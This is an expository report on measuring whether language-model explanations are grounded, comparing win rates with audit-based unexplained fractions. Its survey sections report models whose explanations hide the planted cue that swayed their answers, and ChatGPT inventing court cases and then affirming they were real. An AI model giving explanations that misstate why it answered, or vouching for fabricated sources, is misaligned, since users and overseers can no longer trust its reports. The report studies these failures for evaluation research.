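# Measuring whether language-model explanations are grounded in reasons: win rates and the share of answers left unexplained

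## What it means for an explanation to be grounded, and the two numbers that try to measure it

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. People use these models to decide whether a benefit application meets the rules, or whether a contract lets someone keep a copy of a confidential document, and they often ask for reasons as well. The text giving those reasons is called the model's explanation, or rationale. Evaluators have to check whether the reasons support the decision, which is separate from checking whether the decision is right.

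A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The model then predicts the answer from a context that includes this reasoning, so the reasoning can influence the answer. A post-hoc rationale is written after the answer, when someone asks why the model gave it, so it cannot have influenced that answer, even if it is an excellent argument.

*RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models apply written rules to particular cases, starts with two chains of thought that both end in correctly rejecting the same claim. In one, the model rejects the claim because of a missed deadline, although a valid waiver applied. In the other, it recognises the waiver and rejects the claim for lack of coverage. Both get full marks for accuracy. But suppose a second claimant has the same late filing and the same waiver, and a loss that the rules do cover. Reasoning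 from coverage would now correctly lead to approval, while reasoning from the deadline would lead to another rejection and deny the claimant money they are owed.

### Rules and their exceptions

In the deadline explanation, the deadline exists and the claimant missed it, but the problem is the step from that fact to the decision. The usual vocabulary for such steps comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who argued in 1958 that logicians should look less at geometry and more at how lawyers argue.

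Verheij (2009), in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, goes through Toulmin's best-known example. Someone claims that Harry is a British subject and supports the claim with a datum, that Harry was born in Bermuda. The warrant connects the datum to the claim by stating that a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. The statutes on nationality are the backing for that warrant. The word "generally" leaves room for rebuttals, which are circumstances that set the warrant aside, such as Harry's parents being aliens.

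The insurance-style case fits this layout. The datum is the late filing, the warrant is that late claims generally fail, and the rebuttal is the waiver. In the deadline explanation, the model applied a real rule to a real fact but missed the waiver, which made the rule inapplicable. That kind of error is hard to catch by reading the explanation alone, since every sentence in it may be true.

Hitchcock (2002), in *Toulmin's Warrants*, argues that a warrant is not a premise but a general rule that licenses the inference from grounds to a claim, and that applies beyond the case at hand. Zhao and colleagues cite Toulmin but use "warrant" more broadly, for all the stated support that links rules and evidence to a decision. The broader sense is more useful for judging model explanations, because an auditor has to check the rule, the facts and the step between them together.

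### Grounded, faithful, plausible

An explanation is rationally grounded when its reasons appear in, or follow from, accepted content and together support the answer. The accepted content may be a case file, a set of rules, cited sources, or the model's own stated beliefs. The coverage explanation meets this test, but the deadline explanation fails because its reasons do not support the answer.

An explanation is faithful when it names what caused the model to give its answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) follows Jacovi and Goldberg in defining faithfulness as how accurately an explanation represents the model's reasoning. It notes that this is hard to measure because nobody has a ground-truth record of that reasoning to compare the explanation with.

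An explanation is plausible when a reader finds it convincing, so plausibility depends on the reader. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) give the example of a medical diagnosis full of technical terms, which may impress a layperson while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning in it.

An explanation can have one of these properties and lack another. If the model actually rejected the claim because of the deadline, the deadline explanation is faithful but badly grounded. If it rejected the claim because claims of that kind usually fail, and then wrote out the argument from coverage, that explanation is well grounded but unfaithful. A reader who has never seen the waiver may find both explanations plausible.

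The first two properties rest on an old distinction between a reason that supports an answer and a cause that produced it. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) built an experiment in which the cause is known. Each multiple-choice question included an extra sentence reporting that a domain expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. Across 2,116 questions, adding that sentence raised the rate of choosing the named option by 64 to 68 percentage points in three fairly small models, compared with the same questions without it. The models then explained their choice in a separate step. For three of the four models tested, the explanation attributed the answer to the expert in at most 1.8% of cases. For the fourth, it did so in 6.4%.

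So the explanations mostly left out a very large cause. Because these answers were wrong, no explanation could have justified them. But if the planted sentence had named the right option, a model could have followed the supposed expert and then written a flawless justification from the facts of the question. An auditor checking that justification for support would rightly pass it.

Plausibility and faithfulness can also move in opposite directions. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models explained a prediction by editing the input so that their own decision should change, and an edit counted as faithful if the decision did change. Larger models did better at this. A prompt built around rationales made the edits smaller and closer to the evidence that humans point to, so a reader scoring them by how sensible they looked would have recorded an improvement,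 but the prompt also made them less faithful.

### Whether a model can explain itself at all

Sarkar (2024) raises a more radical objection in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*. When a user asks a model to explain an earlier output, the model runs again and predicts more text that suits the request. A real account of the process would draw on the training data, the parameters or the activations involved in the first output, and Sarkar holds that the model has no access to any of these while writing. On this view, the explanation cannot reflect the process "accurately or otherwise". Asking for the answer and explanation together may well improve the answer, but the explanation still has no link to the mechanism. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they stand outside what they seem to explain.

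The practical worry is misplaced trust. Sarkar describes the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had tried to check a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was and that it could be found in legal databases.

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, replies that this objection mistakes what people want. Someone who asks "why did you say that?" usually wants reasons at the level of content, which would make the answer make sense if they were true. A person who answers the question does not report neural activity and has no access to it, and Choi sees the model's position as the same. Some uncomfortable evidence supports the comparison. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 finding that people confidently give reasons for their choices that demonstrably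 were not the causes.

The two writers agree more than they seem to. Sarkar grants that human explanations rarely mention mechanism and still serve their purpose, and thinks that model-written justifications can help users think critically if the interface warns them what they are reading. The writers still disagree about what users think they are getting, and both answer that question by argument.

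Sarkar's word "impossible" is too strong, however. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), researchers altered a model's hidden activations without changing the visible text, and the model's reports about its internal state changed too, so at least some self-reports depend on that state. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the evidence for introspection mixed. One fine-tuned model seemed to predict its own behaviour from information that the behaviour alone does not reveal, but when models judged whether sentences were grammatical, their answers tracked their own word probabilities no better than they tracked other models' probabilities. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which sets out criteria for genuine introspection, accepts that some apparent cases are confabulation. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) finds that models explain their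 own internals better than other models can, but attributes this advantage to architecture, since a model already computes in its own representational space and an outside model needs extra alignment to read it.

None of this shows that a model consults the causes of a decision when it explains that decision. Eftekharizadeh tested for this by intervening on the models' activations. Editing a direction that encoded the planted expert's choice had the largest effect, but a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of that effect, which weakens the evidence. A fourth model passed on one measure, but flaws in the comparison leave the result open to other interpretations. The verdict on causal access is "not established", which seems about right for the field as a whole, although *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that self-explanations help other models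 predict what a model will do.

For grounding, much of this can stay unresolved. Whether the waiver is in the file does not depend on what happened in the model's activations. Choi's reply does carry a cost, though. The deadline explanation also offers a reason that would make the rejection sensible if nothing stood against it. Content-level reasons are only worth having if somebody checks them against the content, and the lawyer in Sarkar's story went back to the same program instead of to a law library. (Sarkar and the mechanistic study both use "grounded" for a causal tie to the model's inner process. That is faithfulness under another name, and a reader moving between papers can easily trip over it.)

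The word "rational" is similarly confusing, because it might suggest that the model itself has to be a rational agent. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish a thin sense, in which a system is rational if it does what it should, from a thicker one, in which its conduct must also arise in the proper way from inner states such as beliefs. In the thicker sense a toaster is arational rather than irrational, because the norms do not apply to it. They argue that a model trained only to predict text arguably has no beliefs, even if its inner states represent the world, because those states are defective only if they predict text badly, whereas a belief is defective if it is false. Further training that rewards truthfulness can change this. An auditor with a case file does not need to decide whether the model has beliefs. An evaluator who accepts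 the model's own beliefs as supporting content must either decide or consider only what the model states.

### Two numbers

The win rate is the share of side-by-side comparisons in which a human or model judge prefers one system's explanation to a baseline's, with ties handled by a stated rule. The unexplained fraction is the share of answers for which an auditor cannot trace the stated reasoning to content that sufficiently supports the answer.

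The definition above requires only enough grounds to support the answer. Zhao and colleagues, who found incomplete warrants behind an average of 40.2% of correct answers, require every ground that their reference answer requires, even where fewer would do. One of their contract cases has three conditions, and the rule is to answer "negative" if the text contradicts at least one. The model judged all three correctly and answered "negative" because the text contradicted one. This is a valid argument for the right answer, but the benchmark marks it incomplete because the final step didn't use the other two judgments. The definition above would count the answer as explained, so the 40.2% figure is not quite an unexplained fraction in that sense. It also covers only correct answers.

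The two numbers can give sharply conflicting results. Two invented systems, Glossy and Terse, answer the same ten questions correctly and compete with the same baseline.

| Answer | Glossy against baseline | Glossy: enough support? | Terse against baseline | Terse: enough support? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | win | no | loss | yes |
| 2 | win | no | loss | yes |
| 3 | win | yes | win | yes |
| 4 | win | no | loss | yes |
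| 5 | win | no | loss | yes |
| 6 | loss | yes | loss | yes |
| 7 | win | no | win | yes |
| 8 | win | no | loss | no |
| 9 | win | yes | loss | yes |
| 10 | loss | no | loss | yes |
| Total | win rate 80% | unexplained 70% | win rate 20% | unexplained 10% |

Answer 1 could be the waiver case. Glossy writes a well-ordered paragraph about the missed deadline, with dates. Terse writes two short sentences, one on the waiver and one on coverage. The baseline's text is less polished than Glossy's but more polished than Terse's. A judge who sees the texts but not the file may well rank them by polish, in which case Glossy beats the baseline and Terse loses to it.

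A stricter judge that always preferred a grounded explanation to an ungrounded one could not have produced this table if both systems were compared with the same baseline. In answer 1, that baseline would have to be ungrounded to lose to Glossy and grounded to beat Terse. But if each system had its own baseline, even this judge could produce the same win rates. Glossy could beat a baseline whose explanations are as poorly supported as its own, and Terse could lose to one that is just as well supported and better written. We can therefore learn almost nothing about grounding from a win rate reported without its baseline, however careful the judge.

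## Side-by-side comparisons: how a win rate is computed and what it shows

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new system explains its decisions on insurance claims better than an old one. The evaluator draws a sample of claims, has both systems decide and explain each one, and removes anything that would reveal which system wrote which explanation. A judge then reads both explanations for each claim together and picks the better one or calls a tie. Because many judges favor the text in a particular position, the evaluator shows every pair again in the opposite order, and either averages the two verdicts or records a tie if the judge switches sides. Finally, the evaluator counts the new system's wins, ties and losses.

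To compare grounding, the judge also needs to see the claim file and be asked which explanation is better supported. Otherwise it may choose the more polished one, as happened with Glossy and Terse.

### Counting ties

With W wins, T ties and L losses, a common formula is

win rate = (W + ½T) / (W + T + L)

so two evenly matched systems score 50% each. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, use this version for general chatbot answers. Other evaluators give no credit for ties and report W / (W + T + L), or leave ties out and report W / (W + L). Some make the judge choose, so that ties never arise.

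The choice of rule can matter more than the difference between the systems. *Anchored Alignment for Self-Explanations Enhancement* (Villa-Arenas, Nizamoglu and colleagues, 2024) compares a small Llama model's explanations before and after training it to explain its answers better. The paper reports wins, ties and losses separately, so a reader can apply all three rules to the same results.

| Test set | Win / tie / loss (%) | Ties count as nothing | Ties count as half | Ties left out |
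|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA-Rat (algebra) | 12.6 / 70.8 / 16.7 | 12.6% | 48.0% | 43.0% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 21.5 / 60.3 / 18.2 | 21.5% | 51.7% | 54.2% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 26.6 / 53.8 / 19.7 | 26.6% | 53.5% | 57.5% |
| OpenbookQA (science) | 16.7 / 59.6 / 23.7 | 16.7% | 46.5% | 41.3% |

The trained model's win rate on LogiQA is about a quarter or well over half, depending on how ties are counted. Counting each tie as half a win and leaving ties out always put the same system ahead, but leaving them out makes the lead look larger. If ties stay in the total but earn no credit, readers can't tell which system is ahead unless the losses are also reported.

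The number of ties also depends on how the systems produce their texts. A language model picks each next word partly at random. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) compared an 8-billion-parameter model with compressed versions of it, using either separate or shared random draws. It reports that sharing the draws raised the number of ties by 11 to 24% for one of the compressed versions. Win rates generally fell for both models in a comparison, because a tie counted as a win for neither. The ranking also changed.

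### Comparing many explanations per question

The same randomness means that a single explanation may be a poor sample of what a system usually writes. Villa-Arenas and colleagues therefore drew N = 16 explanations per question from each system and compared each one from the first system with each one from the second, which makes N² = 256 pairs. Their formula is

W(M₁, M₂) = (1/|X|) Σₓ (1/N²) Σₙ Σₘ 1[sₙ(M₁) > sₘ(M₂)]

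Here s is an explanation's score, the bracket equals 1 if the first score is higher and 0 otherwise, and the outer sum averages over the questions in the set X. The formula estimates the chance that a random explanation from the first system outscores a random one from the second. For example, with N = 2 and invented scores of 12 and 9 for the first system and 10 and 9 for the second, the four pairs give the first system two wins, one tie and one loss.

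The judge in this study, a larger Llama model, graded each explanation separately rather than comparing two side by side. It used four grades, from "unsatisfactory" to "excellent", for each of five criteria: logical coherence, clarity, relevance, depth of argument and factual accuracy. An explanation's score is the sum of its five grades. This coarse scale probably accounts for many of the ties. Because factual accuracy is only one of the five criteria, a clear and relevant explanation that contains a false claim can outscore a clumsy one that is true. The 256 pairs come from only 32 graded texts, so they carry far less information than 256 separate comparisons would.

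Still, the separate figures show a problem that accuracy alone would have hidden. When the researchers first trained the model only to pick the right option, its accuracy on OpenbookQA rose from 71.7% to 87.4%, but its explanations won just 11.3% of pairs against the untrained model's and lost 34.6%. Their method undid much of this damage, as the table shows. But for questions the model always got wrong, they told the untrained model the right answer, asked it to argue for that answer, and used the argument as an example of a good explanation. This is a little worrying, because such training could well improve a win rate by teaching a model to argue for any answer it is given.

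### Fixed baselines and round robins

With more than two systems, an evaluator can compare each one with the same fixed baseline or run a round robin, which compares every pair. Ranking 22 systems takes 231 comparisons per question with a round robin, but only about 22 with a baseline.

*Unlocking the Potential of Large Language Models for Explainable Recommendations* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) compared five models that explained why a user might like a film, a news story or a game. For each recommendation, every model's explanation was paired with every other's, which made ten pairs, four of them involving any given model. A model's win ratio was the share of its comparisons that it won. In one set of results on news, the ratios were 0.993, 0.757, 0.501, 0.189 and 0.062, close to the 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 that would result if a judge always ranked the five models in the same order.

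These ratios therefore show how regularly the judge put one model above another, and almost nothing about how much better it was. The top model was a version of LLaMA that the researchers had trained to write explanations, and the bottom one was LLaMA without that training. On the game data, the training raised the win ratio from about 0.23 to above 0.99. Five human experts, who scored explanations one at a time, put the improvement in reasonableness there at roughly 10%, and on the news data they found the trained model's explanations about 2% less attractive. (The judge was itself a trained LLaMA, so it may also have favoured its relative.)

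### The Bradley-Terry model

A round robin leaves the evaluator with a grid of win rates. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, turns such a grid into a single strength score for each system. If systems i and j have strengths sᵢ and sⱼ, then

P(i beats j) = e^sᵢ / (e^sᵢ + e^sⱼ)

The odds of winning are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Under this model, the log-odds that i beats j are sᵢ − sⱼ. We can therefore predict the log-odds that A beats C by adding the log-odds that A beats B to the log-odds that B beats C, and then check the prediction by comparing A and C directly.

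*Concept Induction using LLMs* (Barua, Widmer and Hitzler, 2024) provides the data for such a check. Concept induction means finding a description that fits one group of examples and not another. Here the examples were photographs, such as eight of bakeries and eight of apartment buildings. Each explanation was a list of seven concepts meant to capture what the first group had and the second lacked. Some lists came from people, some from GPT-4, and some from ECII, a program that searches for concepts by logical rules over Wikipedia's categories. The analysis covered 265 people recruited online, who each judged 15 of the 45 image sets. For each set, they saw both groups of photographs and two lists, and had to choose one list, so there were no ties.

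Each pairing drew 3,975 choices. The human lists beat GPT-4's by 2,762 to 1,213, and GPT-4's beat ECII's by 2,514 to 1,461. The prediction for the third pairing goes like this:

- human over GPT-4: ln(2,762 / 1,213) = 0.823
- GPT-4 over ECII: ln(2,514 / 1,461) = 0.543
- human over ECII, predicted: 0.823 + 0.543 = 1.366, which is a win rate of 1 / (1 + e^−1.366), or about 80%

The human lists actually beat ECII's by 3,282 to 693, or 83%. Fitting all three pairings at once, with ECII's strength set to 0, gives strengths of about 1.47 for the human lists and 0.59 for GPT-4's. The fitted win rates each differ from the observed ones by only 1.2 percentage points, so one number per source describes these choices quite well. Elo ratings, used in chess and many model rankings, put the same scores on a scale where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. On that scale, the human lists would lead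 ECII's by about 256 points.

Part of the remaining gap probably comes from pooling 45 quite different image sets. Barua and colleagues fitted each set separately, and the results vary a lot. GPT-4's lists lost to ECII's in 12 sets and beat the human lists in 8. For bakeries, GPT-4's list won 63 to 21 against a human list that included "Woman". For beauty salons, GPT-4's list, which included "Public Transport", lost to ECII's by 66 to 22.

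GPT-4 worked from object labels and never saw the photographs, and the researchers suspect that labels such as "tramcar" misled it on that last item. An auditor who treated those labels as the supporting content might have passed the item, but the participants saw a beauty salon and had good reason to reject it.

The win rate also depends on who the judges are. An earlier study with the same settings found an 87% preference for the human lists over ECII's, compared with 83% here. A difference of a few points between win rates from different panels may therefore mean little, even before considering confidence intervals.

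### What a weak baseline does

GPT-4's lists won 31% of the time against the human lists and 63% of the time against ECII's, with the same texts and judges in both cases. A win rate depends on the opponent, so choosing a worse one raises it. If Barua and colleagues had reported only one of these figures, GPT-4 would have looked like a bad explainer or a good one, depending on which figure they reported.

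A weak baseline also makes progress harder to detect. Suppose an improvement multiplies a system's odds of winning by 1.5. Against an equal opponent, its win rate rises from 50% to 60%. Against an opponent it already beats 90% of the time, its win rate rises to only 93%, a change that an evaluator with a few hundred questions could easily miss. A very strong baseline causes the same problem because win rates near 0% also change little.

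Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured this on general tasks such as programming, mathematics and creative writing. They used each of 22 models as the baseline and checked how closely the resulting ranking matched the one from a full round robin. The best and worst models made the poorest baselines. OpenAI's o3, the strongest in the group, beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts could not help rank the other models. With one judge, the rank correlation with the full round robin was 0.96 with the mid-ranking Gemma 3 27B as the baseline and 0.82 with o3. Switching from the best baseline to the worst reduced agreement with human rankings at least as much as switching from the best judge to the worst.

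They advise skipping the outside baseline where possible. If a natural opponent exists, such as the older version of a training method, they recommend comparing with that and drawing no conclusions about other pairs. Two or three systems should all be compared with each other, since this takes no more comparisons than testing each against an outsider. A fixed baseline is needed only for a long ranking. It should preferably come from the middle of the group, after a small trial to check that it separates the systems. These results concern general answers, and explanations might behave differently, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on what the texts are about.

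### Preferences that run in a circle

Adding log-odds works only if preferences follow a consistent order. A judge might instead prefer explanation A to B, B to C, and C to A. This could happen if the judge notices different things in different pairs, such as a missing exception in the first, a clumsy sentence in the second, and length in the third.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) looked for such circles in model judges that compared general answers. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the preferences among three models gave no consistent order on about 4% of instructions when the models were far apart in quality and on 8.5% when they were close. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figure was 21 to 23% regardless of the gap in quality. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also found fewer circles with a stronger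 judge.

Most of this disappeared in the overall win rates. Among 20 models, Xu and colleagues found no cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as long as they showed each pair in both orders. But the win rates didn't fit a single scale perfectly. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. On a single scale, GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. This four-point gap is about the same size as the one in the concept-induction study, where the judges were people.

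Small misfits like this are enough to change a ranking. When the researchers used each of the 20 models in turn as the baseline, only 20% of the models kept the same rank. A round robin scored with Bradley-Terry agreed better with human rankings than the usual fixed baseline, raising one rank correlation from 82.1% to 86.3%. The number of match-ups in a round robin grows quickly as models are added, so the researchers also propose a tournament that matches a new model with opponents of similar strength, which takes five match-ups to add a model to a list of 20.

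Rewording the judge's instructions helped less. A checklist of criteria slightly reduced the number of circles, but asking the judge to reason step by step increased it, as did allowing ties. *ELSPR* (2025), which tries to remove the problem from a judge's training data, also describes the gains from earlier work on six prompt templates as limited.

Grading each explanation alone prevents circular results if each system ends up with one number, such as its average score, but the N² formula can still produce them. Suppose three systems each write three explanations, which score 2, 4 and 9 for the first system, 1, 6 and 8 for the second, and 3, 5 and 7 for the third. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in five of nine pairs, although all three have the same average. Such circles are probably rare in practice. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge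 Inference with the Judgment Distribution* found almost none when it compared whole distributions of scores.

### Why one explanation wins

A win rate doesn't show why any answer won. Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, tried to find those reasons in two existing collections of human choices between model answers. They used GPT-4o to pick out mathematical and logical questions from Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare answers to their own questions, and kept 1,367. They also kept 80 from MT-Bench, a fixed set of test questions.

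They then scored the explanations on 12 attributes: faithfulness, hallucination, repetition, informativeness, plausibility, self-consistency, source consistency, grammar, arithmetic accuracy, conciseness, completeness and correctness. Plausibility meant sounding right "regardless of truth", and source consistency meant not contradicting the problem statement. Faithfulness meant being supported by the model's actual computation or by the provided evidence, which combines what this report calls faithful and grounded. Three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OLMo 32B) scored the explanations, and three of the researchers scored a random sample by hand. They also tried automatic text measures but found them noisy and too sensitive to style.

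Next they trained a small statistical model to predict from the 12 scores which explanation people had chosen. They then used SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among its inputs, to find which attributes the model relied on most. The two collections and four sources of scores gave eight lists of the top five attributes. Correctness is in all eight lists, completeness in seven, and faithfulness in one. Plausibility is in all four lists for Chatbot Arena but only one of the four for MT-Bench.

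This is partly reassuring, since people seem to reward explanations that are right and leave nothing out. But Li and colleagues report no accuracy for the predictor. Their lists rank the attributes against each other but don't show how much of human preference the 12 scores account for together. If the predictor was only slightly better than guessing, we can learn little about human preference from its top-ranked attributes.

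Source consistency, the attribute closest to grounding in supplied material, is in the top five twice, and both times it counts *against* an explanation. It would be odd for people to prefer explanations that contradict the question, and with only 80 questions in that collection, the result may be noise. But one of the paper's examples suggests another reading. One of its two explanations merely repeats the question, and GPT-4o gave it full marks on six attributes, including source consistency and the absence of hallucination, because it made no claims that could contradict the question. People still preferred the other explanation, which attempted the algebra but reached a wrong answer. GPT-4o nevertheless gave that explanation full marks for correctness.

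The researchers also ranked the models separately on each attribute. They counted the explanation with the higher average score as the winner of each pair and converted the results to Elo ratings. The broad order stayed the same, with GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude v1, all models from 2023 or earlier, in the top three places on both collections. But Claude v1 did badly on repetition, and on MT-Bench GPT-3.5-Turbo overtook GPT-4 on self-consistency and arithmetic accuracy. An overall win rate does not show these differences, which would matter to someone choosing a model to explain calculations. The scores behind these rankings come from judges that can miss a plain algebra error, and the study did not measure how well its human scorers agreed.

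### Winning without support

*Multimodal UNcommonsense* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which explanations have to go beyond the evidence. In one example, a model is given a photograph of a backpack on a bench, told that the owner was arrested, and asked to explain why. The reference explanation is that somebody hid illegal drugs in the bag while the owner was in the restroom. Nothing in the photograph could support this. A win rate on such a task measures how good the story is, so a system could win every comparison even with an unexplained fraction close to 100%.

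Even the verdict on the story's quality depended on the judge. The baseline consisted of explanations that people had written and GPT-4o had polished. With GPT-4o as judge, Phi-4-multimodal's explanations beat this baseline 62% of the time on odd-looking pictures and 66% of the time on ordinary pictures with odd outcomes. Human judges chose the more coherent and convincing text in 50 cases of each kind, and they preferred the model's explanation in 32% of the first kind and 56% of the second. In another condition on the odd-looking pictures, the win rate was 63% with GPT-4o as judge and 12% with human judges. A bias toward its own style can't easily explain GPT-4o's verdicts, because GPT-4o had polished the baseline texts.

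Asking the judge directly about grounding helps, but its verdict is still relative. Kawabata and Sugawara (2024), in *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation*, come close to reporting both a win rate and an unexplained fraction for the same outputs. They had Llama-2 7B answer yes-or-no questions from the StrategyQA dataset and give its reasoning, which GPT-4 checked against relevant facts they provided. Of the answers, 59% were correct, but only 19% of those had valid reasoning. If we treat their test of factual and logical soundness as a test of support, the unexplained fraction among correct answers would be about 81%.

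The researchers then trained two verifiers, models that pick the best of several candidate answers. One learned from any reasoning that reached the right answer, and the other from reasoning that had won a knockout tournament in which Llama compared two texts at a time. GPT-4 compared the two verifiers' picks and chose the "more factually grounded and logically consistent" reasoning. The tournament-trained verifier won 56 to 60% of the time across three datasets. When the researchers read 100 pairs per dataset themselves, they preferred its picks 60 to 63% of the time. These figures exclude questions where both verifiers picked the same text. Counting those as ties would pull the win rate towards 50%.

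The 19% covers everything Llama wrote, while the win rate covers only the texts the verifiers picked. A separate test helps connect the two by measuring how often the verifiers pick valid reasoning. For each question, the researchers gave both verifiers five candidates, exactly one of which had valid reasoning. On StrategyQA, the ordinary verifier found it 30% of the time and the tournament-trained one 39%, compared with 20% for guessing. So the verifier that won the side-by-side comparison still picked invalid reasoning in 61% of cases, even though a valid candidate was always available. Longer tournaments, with more candidates and more votes, produced longer winning texts, and verifiers trained on those texts found the valid reasoning less often.

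## Audits that trace each answer to its support

An audit compares an explanation with the material that should support it, rather than with another explanation, as a win rate does. For each answer, the auditor reads the model's reasons and looks for them in the case file, the rules or the cited source. A weak baseline therefore can't inflate the result. But the auditor has to settle several questions before counting anything, and studies that report similar percentages have often settled them differently.

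The auditor starts by splitting the explanation into claims, which are statements that could each be true or false on their own. "She lives 14 km away and her household earns £19,000" contains two. The auditor also decides what counts as support, ideally before reading any answers. If only the case file counts, a true statement that isn't in the file is unsupported.

Next, the auditor compares each claim with that content, which may support it, contradict it or not mention it. The auditor then checks whether the supported claims together justify the answer. This requires rereading the explanation and also searching the file for exceptions, such as the waiver in the late insurance claim. The last step is to count, and there are at least three ways to do it.

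### Three shares from ten answers

Suppose a college pays a travel grant to students who live more than 10 km away and whose household earns less than £25,000. A model decides ten applications and explains its decisions. The auditor accepts only the rule and the student's file as supporting content. (The applications are invented.)

| Application | Decision | Reasons given | Claims supported | Enough support? |
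|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approve, right | lives 14 km away; household earns £19,000 | 2 of 2 | yes |
| 2 | approve, right | lives 12 km away | 1 of 1 | no, missing step |
| 3 | refuse, right | lives 3 km away (file: 13 km) | 0 of 1 | no, false reason |
| 4 | approve, right | lives 15 km away; had the grant last year (not in file) | 1 of 2 | no, unsupported claim |
| 5 | refuse, right | none | 0 of 0 | no explanation |
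| 6 | approve, wrong | lives 11 km away; household earns £21,500 (file: £31,500) | 1 of 2 | no, false reason |
| 7 | approve, right | lives 18 km away; household earns £21,000; works hard (not in file) | 2 of 3 | yes |
| 8 | refuse, right | household earns £40,000 | 1 of 1 | yes |
| 9 | approve, wrong | household earns £17,000 | 1 of 1 | no, missing step |
| 10 | approve, right | lives 16 km away; household earns £24,000 | 2 of 2 | yes |

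The three shares are:

- claim-level share = unsupported claims / all claims = 4/15 = 27%
- answer-level share = answers without enough support / all answers = 6/10 = 60%
- share among correct answers = correct answers without enough support / all correct answers = 4/8 = 50%

The answer-level share is the unexplained fraction defined earlier. The claim-level share is much lower here because it doesn't count what an explanation leaves out. Applications 2, 5 and 9 add nothing to its numerator, although none of them has enough support. Application 7 does add to it because the file doesn't mention hard work, even though the other two claims are enough to justify the grant. A stricter auditor could also fail application 7, raising the answer-level share to 70%. Either rule is reasonable, but readers need to know which one the auditor used.

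The answer-level share also mixes mistakes in the decision with mistakes in the reasons. If the accepted content settles the right answer, a wrong answer can never have enough support. So if a is the model's accuracy and g is the share among correct answers,

answer-level share = (1 − a) + a × g

which here is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. A model could lower this number by getting more decisions right without giving better reasons for any of them. The share among correct answers avoids that problem but has another. It covers different questions for different models, and a weak model that gets only the easy cases right has its reasoning judged only on easy cases.

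### Silence is different from a bad reason

The six unexplained answers in the table fail in four ways, and each way needs a different response. For application 5, somebody can ask the model for its reasons. In application 4, the student may really have had the grant last year, and the college could look that up. In application 2, the model may have checked the income without mentioning it. Application 3 is the worrying case because the model refused it over a distance it got wrong. Refusal was right, since the student's household earns too much, but the model could easily refuse the next student for the same false reason.

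In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) tested 38 models on 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems and distinguished several of these failures. Each problem came with and without a "red herring", an irrelevant passage that left the correct answer unchanged. Some prompts asked for a complete explanation and others asked only for the answer. The models answered every version five times. A judge model, given the worked solution, recorded separately whether the final answer was correct, whether the response contained an explanation, whether its reasoning matched the worked solution, and whether the answer followed from the reasoning.

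If the prompt asked for an explanation and the model gave none, Akimitsu scored the reasoning as failed. If the prompt asked only for an answer and the model gave only that, Akimitsu left the reasoning score blank, because the model had done what the prompt asked.

This rule greatly affects the results. Among 22,477 gradable responses to prompts that asked only for an answer, 13,095 (58%) contained an explanation anyway, and the judge accepted the reasoning in 56% of those. An evaluator could therefore correctly report, from the same responses, that 44% of the explanations had wrong reasoning, that about 26% of all responses had wrong reasoning, or that about 67% of all responses lacked correct reasoning.

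When the prompt did ask for an explanation, the choice of denominator mattered less because most models gave one. On problems without the red herring, 93.2% of responses contained an explanation and 57.9% had correct reasoning, so the failure rate was 42.1% of all responses, or 37.9% of those with an explanation. Some models had reasoned without showing it. In pilot runs, GPT-5.5 often returned a single word or number after several hundred tokens of hidden reasoning, and Akimitsu counted this as no explanation. That seems right for an audit of support, since a reader can't check hidden reasoning.

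Leaving out responses without an explanation can also bias a comparison. When the prompt asked only for an answer, the red herring reduced the share of responses with an explanation from 61% to 55%. The explanations with and without the red herring therefore came from different mixes of models and problems, which alone could account for a difference in their average quality, so Akimitsu left those averages out of the results.

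The separate marks also show how little it means that an answer follows from the reasoning given for it. With an explanation requested and no red herring, the answer followed from the reasoning in 85.9% of responses, but the reasoning was correct in only 57.9%. So in at least 28% of responses, the model argued consistently from bad reasoning. The red herring cut correct reasoning to 45.9% and left the other mark almost unchanged at 84.6%. An auditor who checked only for internal logic would have missed nearly all of the damage. (A second judge model agreed with the first on 97.6% of a sample, but that figure covers the final answers and not the marks for reasoning.)

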